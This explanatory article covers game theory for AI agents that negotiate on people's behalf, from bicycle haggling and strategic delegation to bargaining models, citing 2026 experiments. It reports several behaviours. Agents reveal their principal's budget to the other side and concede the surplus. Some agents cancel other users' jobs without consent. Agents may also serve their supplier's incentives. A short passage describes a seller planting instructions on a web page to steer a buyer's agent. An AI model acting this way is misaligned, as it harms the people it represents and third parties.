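# Strategic incentives for AI agents that negotiate and trade on people's behalf

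## How bargaining for someone differs from chatting with one user

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as searching, writing messages, filling in forms and paying. An agent sent to buy a used bicycle or arrange a meeting has to deal with people, or their agents, who would prefer a different result. Human representatives have always had to do this. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests how well AI agents look after the person they act for, compares them with attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. Most of the tools for analysing such situations come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

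AI agents already shop for people on a small scale. Stripe, a payment company, recorded $20 million of orders from AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). It processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025, so agents' share is roughly one dollar in 2,000. Agent orders are growing fast from almost nothing. A running count by Forter, which sells fraud protection to online shops, put agent orders on its network that week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season (Forter, 2026, *Agentic BFCM*). Although 54% of adults have tried AI for some shopping task, 23% trust it to handle the transaction (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

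A checkout leaves little to haggle over, though, and agents still haggle mostly in experiments. Some online marketplaces do leave room for it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, and an agent called FishBargain, which its makers tried with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

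### One bicycle, two limits

Suppose a buyer who would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle sends an agent to negotiate with a seller who would accept 60. The buyer is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, and the seller is the *counterparty*, the other side, whom the agent does not represent. If the seller also sends an agent, the seller is that agent's principal and the buyer is its counterparty. Companies can be principals too, and *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent in a market.

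Each side's limit is its *reservation price*, the worst price it would still accept. Here it is 100 for the buyer and 60 for the seller. The gap of 40 is the *surplus*, which a deal divides between them. At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60, so the gains total 40 at any price between the limits. At 80 each side gains 20, while at 95 the buyer gains 5 and the seller 35. Without a deal, neither gains anything. If the seller's limit were 110, no price would suit both and the right result would be no sale, but Bergemann and colleagues report that frontier models, the most capable at the time, fail to walk away in such cases.

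The limits often come from each party's *outside option*, which is what that party gets if this negotiation fails. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study in which language models bargain over text, the buyer could get the item on the open market for 2 dollars and the seller could sell it there for 1 dollar. Those market prices serve as the two reservation prices. For the bicycle, suppose a nearby shop sells an equivalent one for 100 and a dealer would give the seller 60. Even if the buyer thinks the bicycle is worth 150, she should not pay more than 100 for it here, because she could go to the shop instead.

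A *policy* is an agent's settled way of responding across situations, which others can learn or predict, such as "refuse anything above 80" or "split the difference after the third round". An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own, and the bicycle sale has many. Suppose the buyer's agent refuses every price above 95 and the seller refuses every price below 95, so they trade at 95. If the buyer's agent alone starts refusing anything above 80, there is no deal and the buyer loses her gain of 5. If the seller alone holds out for 97, he loses his gain of 35. So 95 is an equilibrium, and the same reasoning works for any other price from 60 to 100. Knowing both limits is therefore not enough to predict the price. It also depends heavily on what each side expects of the other, which is how an agent's policy comes to affect people who have never met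 its principal.

### What a counterparty changes

In an ordinary chat, the reply should serve the person who reads it, but a negotiating agent writes to someone other than its principal, and on price that reader gains exactly what the principal loses. The two sides still share some interests. In a bicycle sale, for example, both lose if the deal falls through, and talks that also cover a delivery date or a spare lock may leave room for trades that help both. Shahidi and colleagues note that fees can run high when human agents negotiate against each other and one side wins while the other loses.

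The counterparty also acts on what it expects the agent to do. A seller who has learned that a certain shopping agent always takes the second offer will make a bad first offer and a slightly less bad second one. Because the loss comes from the agent's policy, it recurs for every principal who uses that agent. In an earlier simulated marketplace, researchers at Microsoft saw agents accept the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time, and a seller who knows that has little reason to make a good first proposal. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents spread, much as people created web pages to game search engines' ranking rules.

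A deal is also harder to undo than a chat reply, because a user can ask for another reply but a buyer needs the seller's consent, a returns policy or a court. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it had been given its own value or cost. In one published conversation, a safeguard in the software blocked the trade and both sides got zero, but a real sale may not have such a safeguard.

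A deal affects people outside it. If the first buyer gets the bicycle for 80, another buyer who would have paid 90 goes without it. If many sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, every buyer pays more, including those who have no agent.

Many people's agents are copies of the same model. Citing the security company HUMAN, Mousicos (2026) reports in *Agentic AI* that Meta's assistant Muse made 72% of daily requests from AI agents in October 2026, even though some retailers block it. A shop that learns how Muse responds can therefore predict how most of its automated visitors will respond. When buyer and seller use the same model, either can also rehearse against a copy of the other's agent before negotiating.

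| | Chat with one user | Agent with a human | Agent with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the agent's words | The user it serves | Someone it does not serve | A program that serves someone else |
| Conflict over the result | Occasional | Normal, on price | Normal, on price |
| Who studies the agent's policy | Users in search of loopholes | People who deal with it often | Developers who can run thousands of trial negotiations |
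| Repairing a bad reply | Ask again | Ask the other side to let you out | The same, and deals may close in seconds |
| One model on both sides | No | No | Possible |

### How a good chat reply gives the surplus away

Suppose the buyer asks her own agent how the negotiation is going. A good answer is full and candid: she can go up to 100, the shop charges 100 for the same model, and she needs the bicycle by Monday. The seller then asks the agent how much its client can spend, and the agent, out of the same habit, sends him the same answer.

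Before that message, the seller had to guess the buyer's limit. Suppose he thought it was equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120, and he could name only one final price. The buyer would accept a price p with probability (120 − p)/60, and the sale would earn him p − 60, so his expected profit is highest at p = 90. He would ask 90, and the buyer would keep 10. After the message he asks 100 or slightly less, and she keeps almost nothing. If her limit had been 80, revealing it would have saved a sale that a price of 90 would have lost, but the seller would have asked 80 and she would still have gained nothing.

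An accommodating agent can do the same damage without disclosing anything. The seller opens at 110. The agent says this is over budget, the seller comes down to 100, and the agent accepts because the price fits the instruction "up to 100". The buyer gets her bicycle, but the whole surplus of 40 goes to the seller.

Microsoft's test produced a similar result. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always played the seller and always opened above the buyer's limit. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash itself) took turns as the buyer's agent. Almost every deal closed, and all four models ended with a share of the surplus at or near zero. Carelessness explains the result for GPT-4.1, which in 95% of tasks neither gathered information nor argued for its principal. But the other three negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of tasks and still got a poor price. An explicit instruction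 to fight for the user raised GPT-5.4's share by 0.12, which is worth about 5 in the bicycle example.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trace the fault to the training that makes assistants pleasant by rewarding openness and agreement. Before any training in bargaining, their small model of 4 billion parameters revealed the buyer's limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages. Its first offer averaged 96% of the limit, or 96 for the bicycle, and its average result was worth 17% of the surplus to the buyer, equivalent to paying 93. The researchers then trained it on examples of bargaining and by trial and error, with the buyer's gain as the reward. The disclosures almost disappeared, first offers fell to 36% of the limit, and the buyer's share of the surplus rose to 84%, equivalent to paying between 66 and 67.

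Those figures come from an adapted version of Microsoft's price test, in which GPT-4.1 kept 80% of the surplus and the newer GPT-5.5 kept 98.5%. The 80% is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's score near zero in the original test. A different seller or different instructions could explain the gap, but that is a guess, and neither number should be treated as a general measure of GPT-4.1's bargaining skill. GPT-5.5's result does show that at least one language model can hold a price.

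Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a subtler version of this habit in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Models worked out early and accurately what the other side cared about, and often responded to it, but didn't consistently ask for something they valued in return. That would be good service in a chat. Conceding doesn't reliably lead to more agreements either. In the 15,000 negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five frontier models, the buyer that conceded most readily won the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals.

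### Chat is strategic too

An obvious objection to drawing the line here is that chat also has conflicts. Users try to talk models out of their rules, and they share the phrasings that work. Models flatter users, because training on human approval rewards agreement. And the *operator*, the company that builds a model into its own product, may want something the user does not. For example, a shop would prefer its assistant to recommend the more expensive bicycle.

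Much of this is right, and it makes several of the contrasts matters of degree. People who hunt for loopholes act on what they expect of a policy, just as a seller does, and a phrasing that works on one copy of a model tends to work on all of them. Harm that is hard to undo can also occur without a counterparty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and loses every file on it. Chat can also hurt outsiders, for example through a malicious review.

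A model that flatters its user serves them badly, but no counterparty profits from each lapse or adjusts an offer to exploit it, as one can in a negotiation.

The operator's case is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to be helpful to "the people it works with or on behalf of". In a chat with one user, those are the same person. When an operator provides the chat, it may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them, according to the wording reproduced in the forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. That rule works well enough for a help desk. But when a shop's chatbot haggles with customers, the customer is both the user of the chat and the counterparty in the sale, and those roles call for different treatment. How the agent should treat the customer therefore depends on whom it represents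 and against whom, not on whether the exchange looks like an ordinary chat.

Two differences do seem to be of kind. One is that a negotiation has a legitimate opponent. When a user presses a model for something that nobody should hand over, the model can refuse with little harm. But a seller who asks 95 for a bicycle is doing nothing wrong, and an agent that refuses every such request costs its principal up to 40. Declining when in doubt, a sensible default in chat, is therefore not a safe one in negotiation. Rules about whose orders to follow don't solve this problem. OpenAI lists being misled by a third party among the risks, with instructions hidden in a website as the example, and its remedy is a chain of command that ranks whose instructions count. That should stop a seller who plants "pay 100" on a web page. But if the seller asks "what's your budget?", the agent can still reveal it,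 because answering a question doesn't require following an order.

An agent bargaining for someone may also face another copy of the same model. When millions of people chat with one model, one person's reply doesn't affect another's. But when two copies negotiate a sale, the same habits produce both the offer and the response. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the parties' actual priorities did. If that holds between copies, the price of a bicycle may depend mainly on which agent happened to name a number first, which neither principal is likely to have thought about.

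## What a principal gains and loses by sending an agent

Shahidi and colleagues list three reasons to send an agent: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the principal wants to hide who is asking. Game theory adds a less obvious reason, which is that an agent may get a better result because its goals differ from its principal's. Economists use the term *strategic delegation* for giving an agent goals different from one's own because of how others will respond to them.

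*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about it in 1956 and 1960. A player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions is bound by them. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle tells her agent to refuse any price above 70, and then goes where nobody can reach her. Bargaining in person, she would pay 90 rather than lose the bicycle, and a seller who knew that would hold out for 90. Her agent can't agree to that price, so a seller who knows about the instructions has to choose between selling at 70, which gains him 10, and not selling. He should sell at 70, which gains her 30.

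### Aggressive agents when firms choose quantities

John Vickers (1985) applied the idea to companies, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked it out for two competing firms. In their model, each owner cares only about profit but can base a manager's pay on any mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's pay schemes and then compete. Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners "will almost never tell their managers to maximize profits".

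Suppose firms A and B make the same product. The market price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If A makes *a* units and B makes *b*, A's profit is (90 − a − b) × a, which is highest when a = (90 − b)/2. So A's most profitable output falls by half a unit for every extra unit B makes, and B's falls in the same way when A makes more. If both maximise profit, each makes 30, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × 30 = 900.

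A would do better if B expected it to make 45. B's best reply would be to make 22.5, the price would be 32.5, and A would earn 22.5 per unit on 45 units, or 1,012.5 in total. But announcing 45 doesn't work. If B believed the announcement and made 22.5, A would earn more by making only 33.75, so B has no reason to believe it.

An agent solves A's problem. Suppose A's agent maximises profit plus a bonus of 22.5 for every unit sold. Its best output is then (112.5 − b)/2, while B's is still (90 − a)/2, and both conditions hold when A produces 45 units and B produces 22.5. A earns 1,012.5 and B earns 506.25. The agent produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and A gains because B responds by producing less. A human manager would collect the bonus, so Fershtman and Judd assume that the owner can cut fixed pay to match. For an AI agent, the bonus can be just a line in the prompt, the written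 instructions a language model works from.

If nothing ever changed, A could instead order an output of exactly 45. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners choose goals because demand and costs are uncertain, and a manager with a goal can respond to changes in them.

B can also send an aggressive agent. When each firm picks the best bonus given the other's, both settle on 18 per unit. Each then makes 36 units, the price falls to 28, and each firm earns 18 per unit, or 18 × 36 = 648 in total. That is 28% less than if neither had used such an agent, yet neither firm can earn more by changing only its own bonus. A firm that dropped the bonus while its rival kept it would earn only 576.

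The firms' customers benefit from this. They buy 72 units instead of 60 and pay 28 per unit instead of 40. The difference between the most they were willing to pay and what they actually pay rises from 1,800 to 2,592 in total. This gain of 792 is more than the firms' combined loss of 504.

### Softer agents when firms choose prices

Now suppose that A and B sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. Each sells 30 units plus its rival's price minus its own, so a firm that charges 5 less than its rival sells 35. Each unit still costs 10. A firm's most profitable price is 20 plus half its rival's. If both maximise profit, each charges 40, sells 30 units and earns 900, as before.

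This time A should charge its agent 22.5 for every unit it sells. A bonus for sales would backfire, because A's agent would cut its price and B would respond by cutting its own. With the charge, the agent sets a price of 55, B raises its price to 47.5, and A earns 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.5. B earns 1,406.25 without doing anything unusual. If both firms use soft agents, the best charge is 30 per unit, both prices are 70, and each firm earns 1,800.

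| Who uses an agent with altered goals | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 900 each | 900 each |
| A only | A 1,012.5, B 506.25 | A 1,012.5, B 1,406.25 |
| Both | 648 each | 1,800 each |
| Price when both do | 28, down from 40 | 70, up from 40 |

The 1,800 is exaggerated because buyers in this example always take 60 units, whatever the price. In real markets, some would stop buying as the price rose, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on this assumption. Fershtman and Judd find that owners who compete on price pay their managers to keep sales low. Like them, Sklivas (1987) found that delegation pushes quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

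So the best temperament for an agent depends on how the other side responds. Toughness helps when the other side gives way, but if it would respond in kind, a soft agent does better. Haggling over one bicycle is closer to the quantity game, since a seller who faces a firm limit of 70 may concede. But two tough agents may fail to trade at all. If the buyer's agent cannot go above 70 and the seller's cannot go below 90, they lose the whole surplus of 40.

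Experiments with language models also suggest that the right setting varies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which one model bought supplies from another. Each prompt stated how patient the agents were, meaning how much of a deal's value they kept if it came a round later. A company can state any number, regardless of how much it would really lose by waiting, so this is strategic delegation in its simplest form. The stated patience explained 90% of the differences in surplus division that the experiment's design produced. The best number to state depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

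### When nobody can see the instructions

In Liang and Xu's experiment, both sides knew the patience figures, just as Fershtman and Judd's managers know each other's pay schemes. The main objection to the theory is that real prompts are usually hidden.

If B could not read A's instructions in the quantity game, but expected an aggressive agent and made only 22.5 units, A would do best to remove the bonus in secret, make 33.75 and earn about 1,139. B can work this out, so it doesn't cut its output, and both firms make 30 units and earn 900. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed more generally that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of hiring an agent, and that agent and principal have the same preferences over income and effort. Companies seem to behave accordingly. They adjust production in response to a rival's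 revenue-based executive pay when it is disclosed, but there is no similar sign that they do so when it isn't.

A seller has little reason to believe an AI agent that writes "I'm not authorised to go above 70", because an agent authorised to go up to 100 can write the same sentence. Showing the seller a prompt doesn't help much either, since he cannot tell whether the agent is using that prompt or will still be using it in a minute.

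Katz thought his conditions would typically fail. When they do, a clause written for another purpose, such as sharing risk, can also commit the agent. An AI agent's spending cap could have this effect. Suppose many buyers cap their agents at 80 because they worry about errors and fraud. A seller who knows this has some reason to believe that an agent cannot pay 90, even though no buyer set the cap to influence the seller.

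Hidden instructions can also matter when one side moves first, as in the games that *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* analyses. Suppose the seller makes one final offer. If he expects the buyer's agent to refuse anything above 70, he asks 70, and the buyer has no reason to relax the instruction because she loses nothing by keeping it. If he expects the agent to accept 95, he asks 95, and a secretly strict agent only loses her the sale. A hidden instruction can therefore sustain an expectation that helps the buyer, but something else has to create that expectation.

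Negotiators may learn the incentives of the other side's agent from experience. Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption that managers know each other's incentives by pointing out that pay schemes change rarely and that managers who meet repeatedly would learn them. Negotiators could learn an AI agent's tendencies faster, since so many agents are copies of one model. Even knowing only the vendor gives them a fair idea of how an agent bargains. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves under a common prompt, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. But a private prompt can shift such tendencies, so the vendor's name isn't conclusive. Code that the other side can read and check, covered in the section on commitments, would be stronger evidence.

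A platform could also require agents to disclose their goals. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Erlei on markets where sellers are experts who know more than their customers, as a mechanic does. Experts who delegated to an AI with a transparent objective out-competed self-interested ones. That fits the theory, and in this case the soft agent gave its principal the advantage. But in the paper's own simulations, AI sellers instructed to care about overall efficiency often lost money, although staying out of the market would have left them at zero.

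Being predictable to the other side is an advantage only if an agent has the right disposition for bargaining. A chat assistant's agreeable habits in effect commit its principal to making concessions, which is a disadvantage when haggling.

### What the agent doesn't know

Even an ordinary goal is usually hard to convey to an agent, yet strategic delegation assumes that a principal can set the agent's goal precisely. Shahidi and colleagues separate two problems. People cannot fully state what they want, and agents misread or invent part of what people did state. The difficulty grows with the number of things that matter to the principal. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while someone buying one also cares about schools, noise, commuting and much else, so small errors about each can together lead the agent to choose the wrong house.

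The bicycle buyer has the same problem on a smaller scale. She told her agent "up to 100", thinking of a bicycle that fits her. If the agent pays 65 for one with a frame too small, which she values at 40, she loses 25 even though the agent bargained well. She could have it check with her before closing, but then she has to be reachable, and an agent that can always consult her is a poor way to commit to 70. Project Swap, an experiment discussed under "When one side has the better agent", measured how well agents knew the people they traded for.

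Instructions also differ because the people who write them differ. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write one playbook for an AI agent that would buy a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. The agents then negotiated with those of other participants. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000. Participants earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won, and they could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their playbooks. Since they all had the same goal, differences in taste should not have affected the results.

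The results still varied widely, with clusters at zero and at an even split. They varied at least as much as when people haggled over the same car themselves. Characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, explained 63%. The agents had no information about who wrote their instructions, so the writers' traits must have affected the results through the wording. Better models made little difference.

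Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI to pursue one's objective "machine fluency". If this skill is as uneven as their results suggest, some people who send an agent will negotiate poorly because they instruct it badly. That unevenness would also weaken the practical case for strategic delegation, since a principal who struggles to get an agent to pursue the plain goal of a low price is unlikely to succeed with a carefully distorted one.

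Clear goals don't guarantee a sensible deal either. Liang and Xu gave their agents the exact formulas for profit, but the weakest group of models still agreed to contracts that lost one party money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

### Whom the agent serves

An agent's goals may also differ from its principal's because someone else set them. The bicycle buyer probably didn't build her agent. It may come from the marketplace where the seller advertises, from a company that customises another firm's model, or from the model's developer. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* contrasts agents that users bring to a platform with "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowing an agent is convenient, but it leaves the platform in control of how the agent behaves.

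This can cost the buyer money even if no one intends harm. Suppose the supplier takes 5% of the sale price. It collects 3.50 if the buyer pays 70 and 4.75 if she pays 95, so it gains 1.25 when she pays 25 more. If it instead earns a flat fee for each completed sale, it would rather she pay 99 than walk away. An advertiser might also pay to have its bicycles shown first, and the agent could then bargain hard and honestly over a bicycle that isn't the best one for her. In the pricing example above, a vendor that supplied both firms and took a share of their profits would want both agents to be soft, which would suit the firms but raise prices for their customers.

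Human agents have conflicts like these too. An estate agent on commission, for example, prefers a quick sale to none. But the buyer can ask an estate agent who pays the commission, while an AI agent may not have been told about its supplier's arrangements, and its tendencies may come from training that nobody outside the developer has seen. Its results are also hard to interpret, because an agent that pays 95 may be disloyal, badly instructed, or dealing with a stubborn seller. To tell these apart, the buyer would need to compare many similar purchases, and usually only the supplier has the records.

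Hiding an agent's instructions weakens strategic delegation and also protects disloyal agents. Disclosing the incentives of the agent's supplier, but not the principal's limit, would help with both problems. A seller who learns that a buyer's agent earns nothing from closing a sale has a reason to take its refusals seriously.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

Even loyal agents can leave their principals worse off as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements for users who share something scarce. In one, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The experiment covered 77 scenarios and up to five models. The shared resources were a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a fully booked clinic calendar, and group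 orders or bookings. The researchers chose tasks that current models could easily do for one user, so that any gap between the two arrangements would come from coordination.

The separate agents did worse in all four settings. The table gives average scores for two Claude models, with Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent each |
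|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as paying more than an even share of a holiday let so that others could pay less. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did. When the agents could not message each other, their score on the computing budget fell to 7% and 2%. But in the clinic, where the agents could read shared patient notes, they usually did at least as well without messaging.

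This partly resembles the 648 result from the quantity game. In that game, one agent acting for both firms would make 45 units in total and earn each firm 1,012.5. Separate profit-maximisers earn 900 each, and separate agents with aggressive goals earn 648 each. In both cases, agents that each serve one principal leave the group worse off than one agent serving them all would.

But the causes are mostly different. The firms lose money even though their agents carry out their goals perfectly and predict each other correctly. Many of the agents in *Worse Together* failed at more basic steps. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but the request was in its context when it committed in only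 47–67%.

The remedies differ too. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when they reran the orders unchanged. In the clinic, firmer instructions on booking raised the separate agents to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator. Reading each other's messages would not help the two firms, because each would still earn more by keeping its aggressive agent, whatever the other wrote.

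Aggression wasn't clearly the problem either. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because someone was setting priorities, though the users whose jobs were cancelled may have been worse off. The scores are for the group, so they don't show whether any one user would have gained by switching to a more selfish agent, which is the question behind the 648 result.

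In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) treat the design of agents as a game between the people who deploy them, show that its equilibria can harm everyone involved, and propose mediation as a solution. Mediation seems right for patients who share a calendar. Paliskara and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding a lead agent to teams sharing the computing budget. With four or eight users, teams whose lead ranked jobs by value outperformed even the coordinator.

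When rival sellers share a single agent, however, it acts as a cartel at their customers' expense, earning each firm 1,012.5 by raising the price from 28 to 55. In the bicycle sale, a single agent acting for both sides would know the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest, so it would easily find that a deal is possible, but it would still have to choose which side the price should favour.

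## Patience and alternatives: where bargaining power comes from

Even a mediator who knew both the buyer's and the seller's limits on the bicycle would need a rule for dividing the 40. Game theorists have two well-known answers, which together identify the main sources of bargaining power as the ability to wait and a good alternative to the deal.

### Nash's split and Rubinstein's haggling

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) asked what division would be reasonable, without modeling the haggling. He set four conditions. No other deal should be better for both sides. Parties in identical positions should gain the same amount. Changing the units used to measure one side's gains should not change the deal. Removing deals the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the one they choose. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product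 of the two gains, each measured from what that party gets without a deal. For the bicycle, the product at price p is (100 − p) × (p − 60). It is 300 at a price of 70 or 90 and peaks at 400 at a price of 80, where each side gains 20.

Nash's rule does not include time. Ariel Rubinstein (1982) added it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a price, starting with the buyer, until one accepts the other's offer. A gain is worth less to both of them the later it comes. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a gain's value that remains if it comes one round later. A higher number means more patience. At 0.9, a gain of 20 in the next round is worth 18 today.

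Let d1 be the discount factor of whoever proposes first, here the buyer, and d2 the seller's. Let x be the buyer's share of the surplus when she proposes, and y the seller's share when he does.

1. If the seller refuses her offer, he proposes next and gets y, which is worth d2·y to him now. She has to offer him that much and no more, so x = 1 − d2·y.
2. On his turn he faces the same problem, so y = 1 − d1·x.
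3. Substituting for y gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. The buyer gets about 21 of the 40 and the price is about 79. If the seller's discount factor falls to 0.8, perhaps because he is moving house, x rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. The buyer now gets about 28.6 and the price is about 71.4, although nothing about her has changed.

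The two settle on the first offer, so neither waits, but the prospect of waiting determines the price. It also rules out most of the equilibria described at the start, such as the one in which the seller refuses everything below 95. If the buyer offers 85, the seller gains 25 by accepting but only about 21, a round later, by refusing. He should therefore accept unless he has made himself unable to (see the section on commitments).

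When rounds are short, Rubinstein's result is close to Nash's. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each party, the price is 79.9. If the parties differ in patience, the split depends on the ratio of their losses per round. A buyer who loses 1% per round facing a seller who loses 2% gets about two-thirds of the surplus, for a price of about 73. If rounds become ten times faster, reducing the losses to 0.1% and 0.2%, the price barely changes.

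### When haggling costs almost nothing

Waiting is a burden because the buyer has no bicycle in the meantime and someone has to spend the evening writing messages. An AI agent removes most of the work of messaging, but it doesn't make going without a bicycle any easier.

Suppose a person haggling alone finds each extra round such a nuisance that their discount factor is 0.8, while a person with an agent has a discount factor of 0.99. These numbers exaggerate the difference, but they show the direction of the effect. The buyer still proposes first.

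| Who has an agent | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Buyer only | 38.5 | 1.5 | 61.5 |
| Seller only | 1.9 | 38.1 | 98.1 |
| Both | 20.1 | 19.9 | 79.9 |

The agent is worth about 16 to the buyer as long as the seller has none. If the seller gets one too, the buyer loses that advantage, but she would lose nearly everything if she gave up her own agent. When both sides have agents, the price depends on how urgently the buyer and seller need the deal, and a seller who has to move out on Friday is still in a hurry even if his agent replies quickly.

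Software can also haggle with many sellers at once. Suppose ten people are selling similar bicycles, and the lowest price each will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, independently of the others. A final offer of 70 to one seller has a 25% chance of success. The same offer to all ten has a 94% chance that at least one accepts. To get that chance from a single seller, the buyer would have to offer about 98.

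Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, calculate how many negotiations a company should run when it needs one item and has time for only one round of talks. In their reference market of 20 sellers, a single negotiator should be willing to pay up to 4% more than the average of the sellers' minimum prices, and succeeds 54% of the time. The best plan uses 13 negotiators, each willing to pay only up to 35% less than that average, and succeeds 90% of the time. Contacting all 20 sellers would be worse because negotiating and backing out of surplus agreements both have costs.

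The method works because a buyer can infer little from one seller's refusal about whether the next will refuse. When Xu and Zhu made sellers' limits strongly correlated in a similar market, a plan that ignored the correlation lost over 90% of its expected profit. The better plan used four negotiators and let them pay more. Sellers whose agents are copies of one model might also refuse together, but Xu and Zhu did not model how sellers choose their strategies.

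Searching widely for bargains no longer gives buyers an advantage if sellers search just as widely. Suppose five buyers would each pay 100 and three sellers would each accept 60. If anyone is about to buy at 80, a buyer who would otherwise go without can offer 85, and this continues until the price is close to 100. With three buyers and five sellers, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 60. So when both sides can search easily, the price depends more on whether buyers or sellers are scarce than on who haggles better.

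### Deadlines, fixed prices and empty offers

In Rubinstein's model, bargaining can continue forever. If there is a deadline, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the last offer. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 60, the buyer will pay no more than 100, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. If there is time for only two offers, the buyer's and then the seller's, the seller could ask for 100 in the last round and gain 40. That future gain is worth 36 to him now, so the buyer has to open at 96. If there is time for the buyer to make a third offer, she can open at about 64.

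An agent also has to notice that time is running out. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract in four to six minutes, on a simulated clock that advanced further for longer messages. When the agents were told the time limit only at the start, those running on the chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Telling them the remaining time at every turn raised this to 32%. With a limit on turns instead of minutes, the same agents reached a deal in 98–100% of negotiations, so they could negotiate well enough. GPT-4.1 did better under the time limit, at 45% without updates and 72% with them. For GPT-5.1, a repeated reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown, which suggests that not knowing the remaining time was only part of the problem.

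Patience is of little use against a posted price. A shop that charges 95 at its checkout won't consider a counteroffer, because with thousands of customers it loses little by turning one haggler away. The buyer can pay 95, wait for a sale or go elsewhere, and her agent helps mainly by finding other sellers. Since agents now buy mostly through ordinary checkouts, alternatives probably matter more to them than patience does.

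Bargaining in parallel also wastes sellers' acceptances. In the example with ten sellers, an average of 2.5 accept the offer of 70, but the buyer wants only one bicycle, so about 62% of acceptances don't lead to a sale. If many buyers do this, sellers will learn that accepting an offer usually doesn't produce a sale, and they may stop answering even serious buyers. Xu and Zhu recommend limiting how often agents may contact sellers and counting the use of sellers' attention as a drawback. Deposits could help too. If the buyer had to forfeit 5 to each seller who accepted but didn't get the sale, her ten offers would cost her about 8 on average, and she would have a reason to send fewer.

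### Alternatives, and who can reach them

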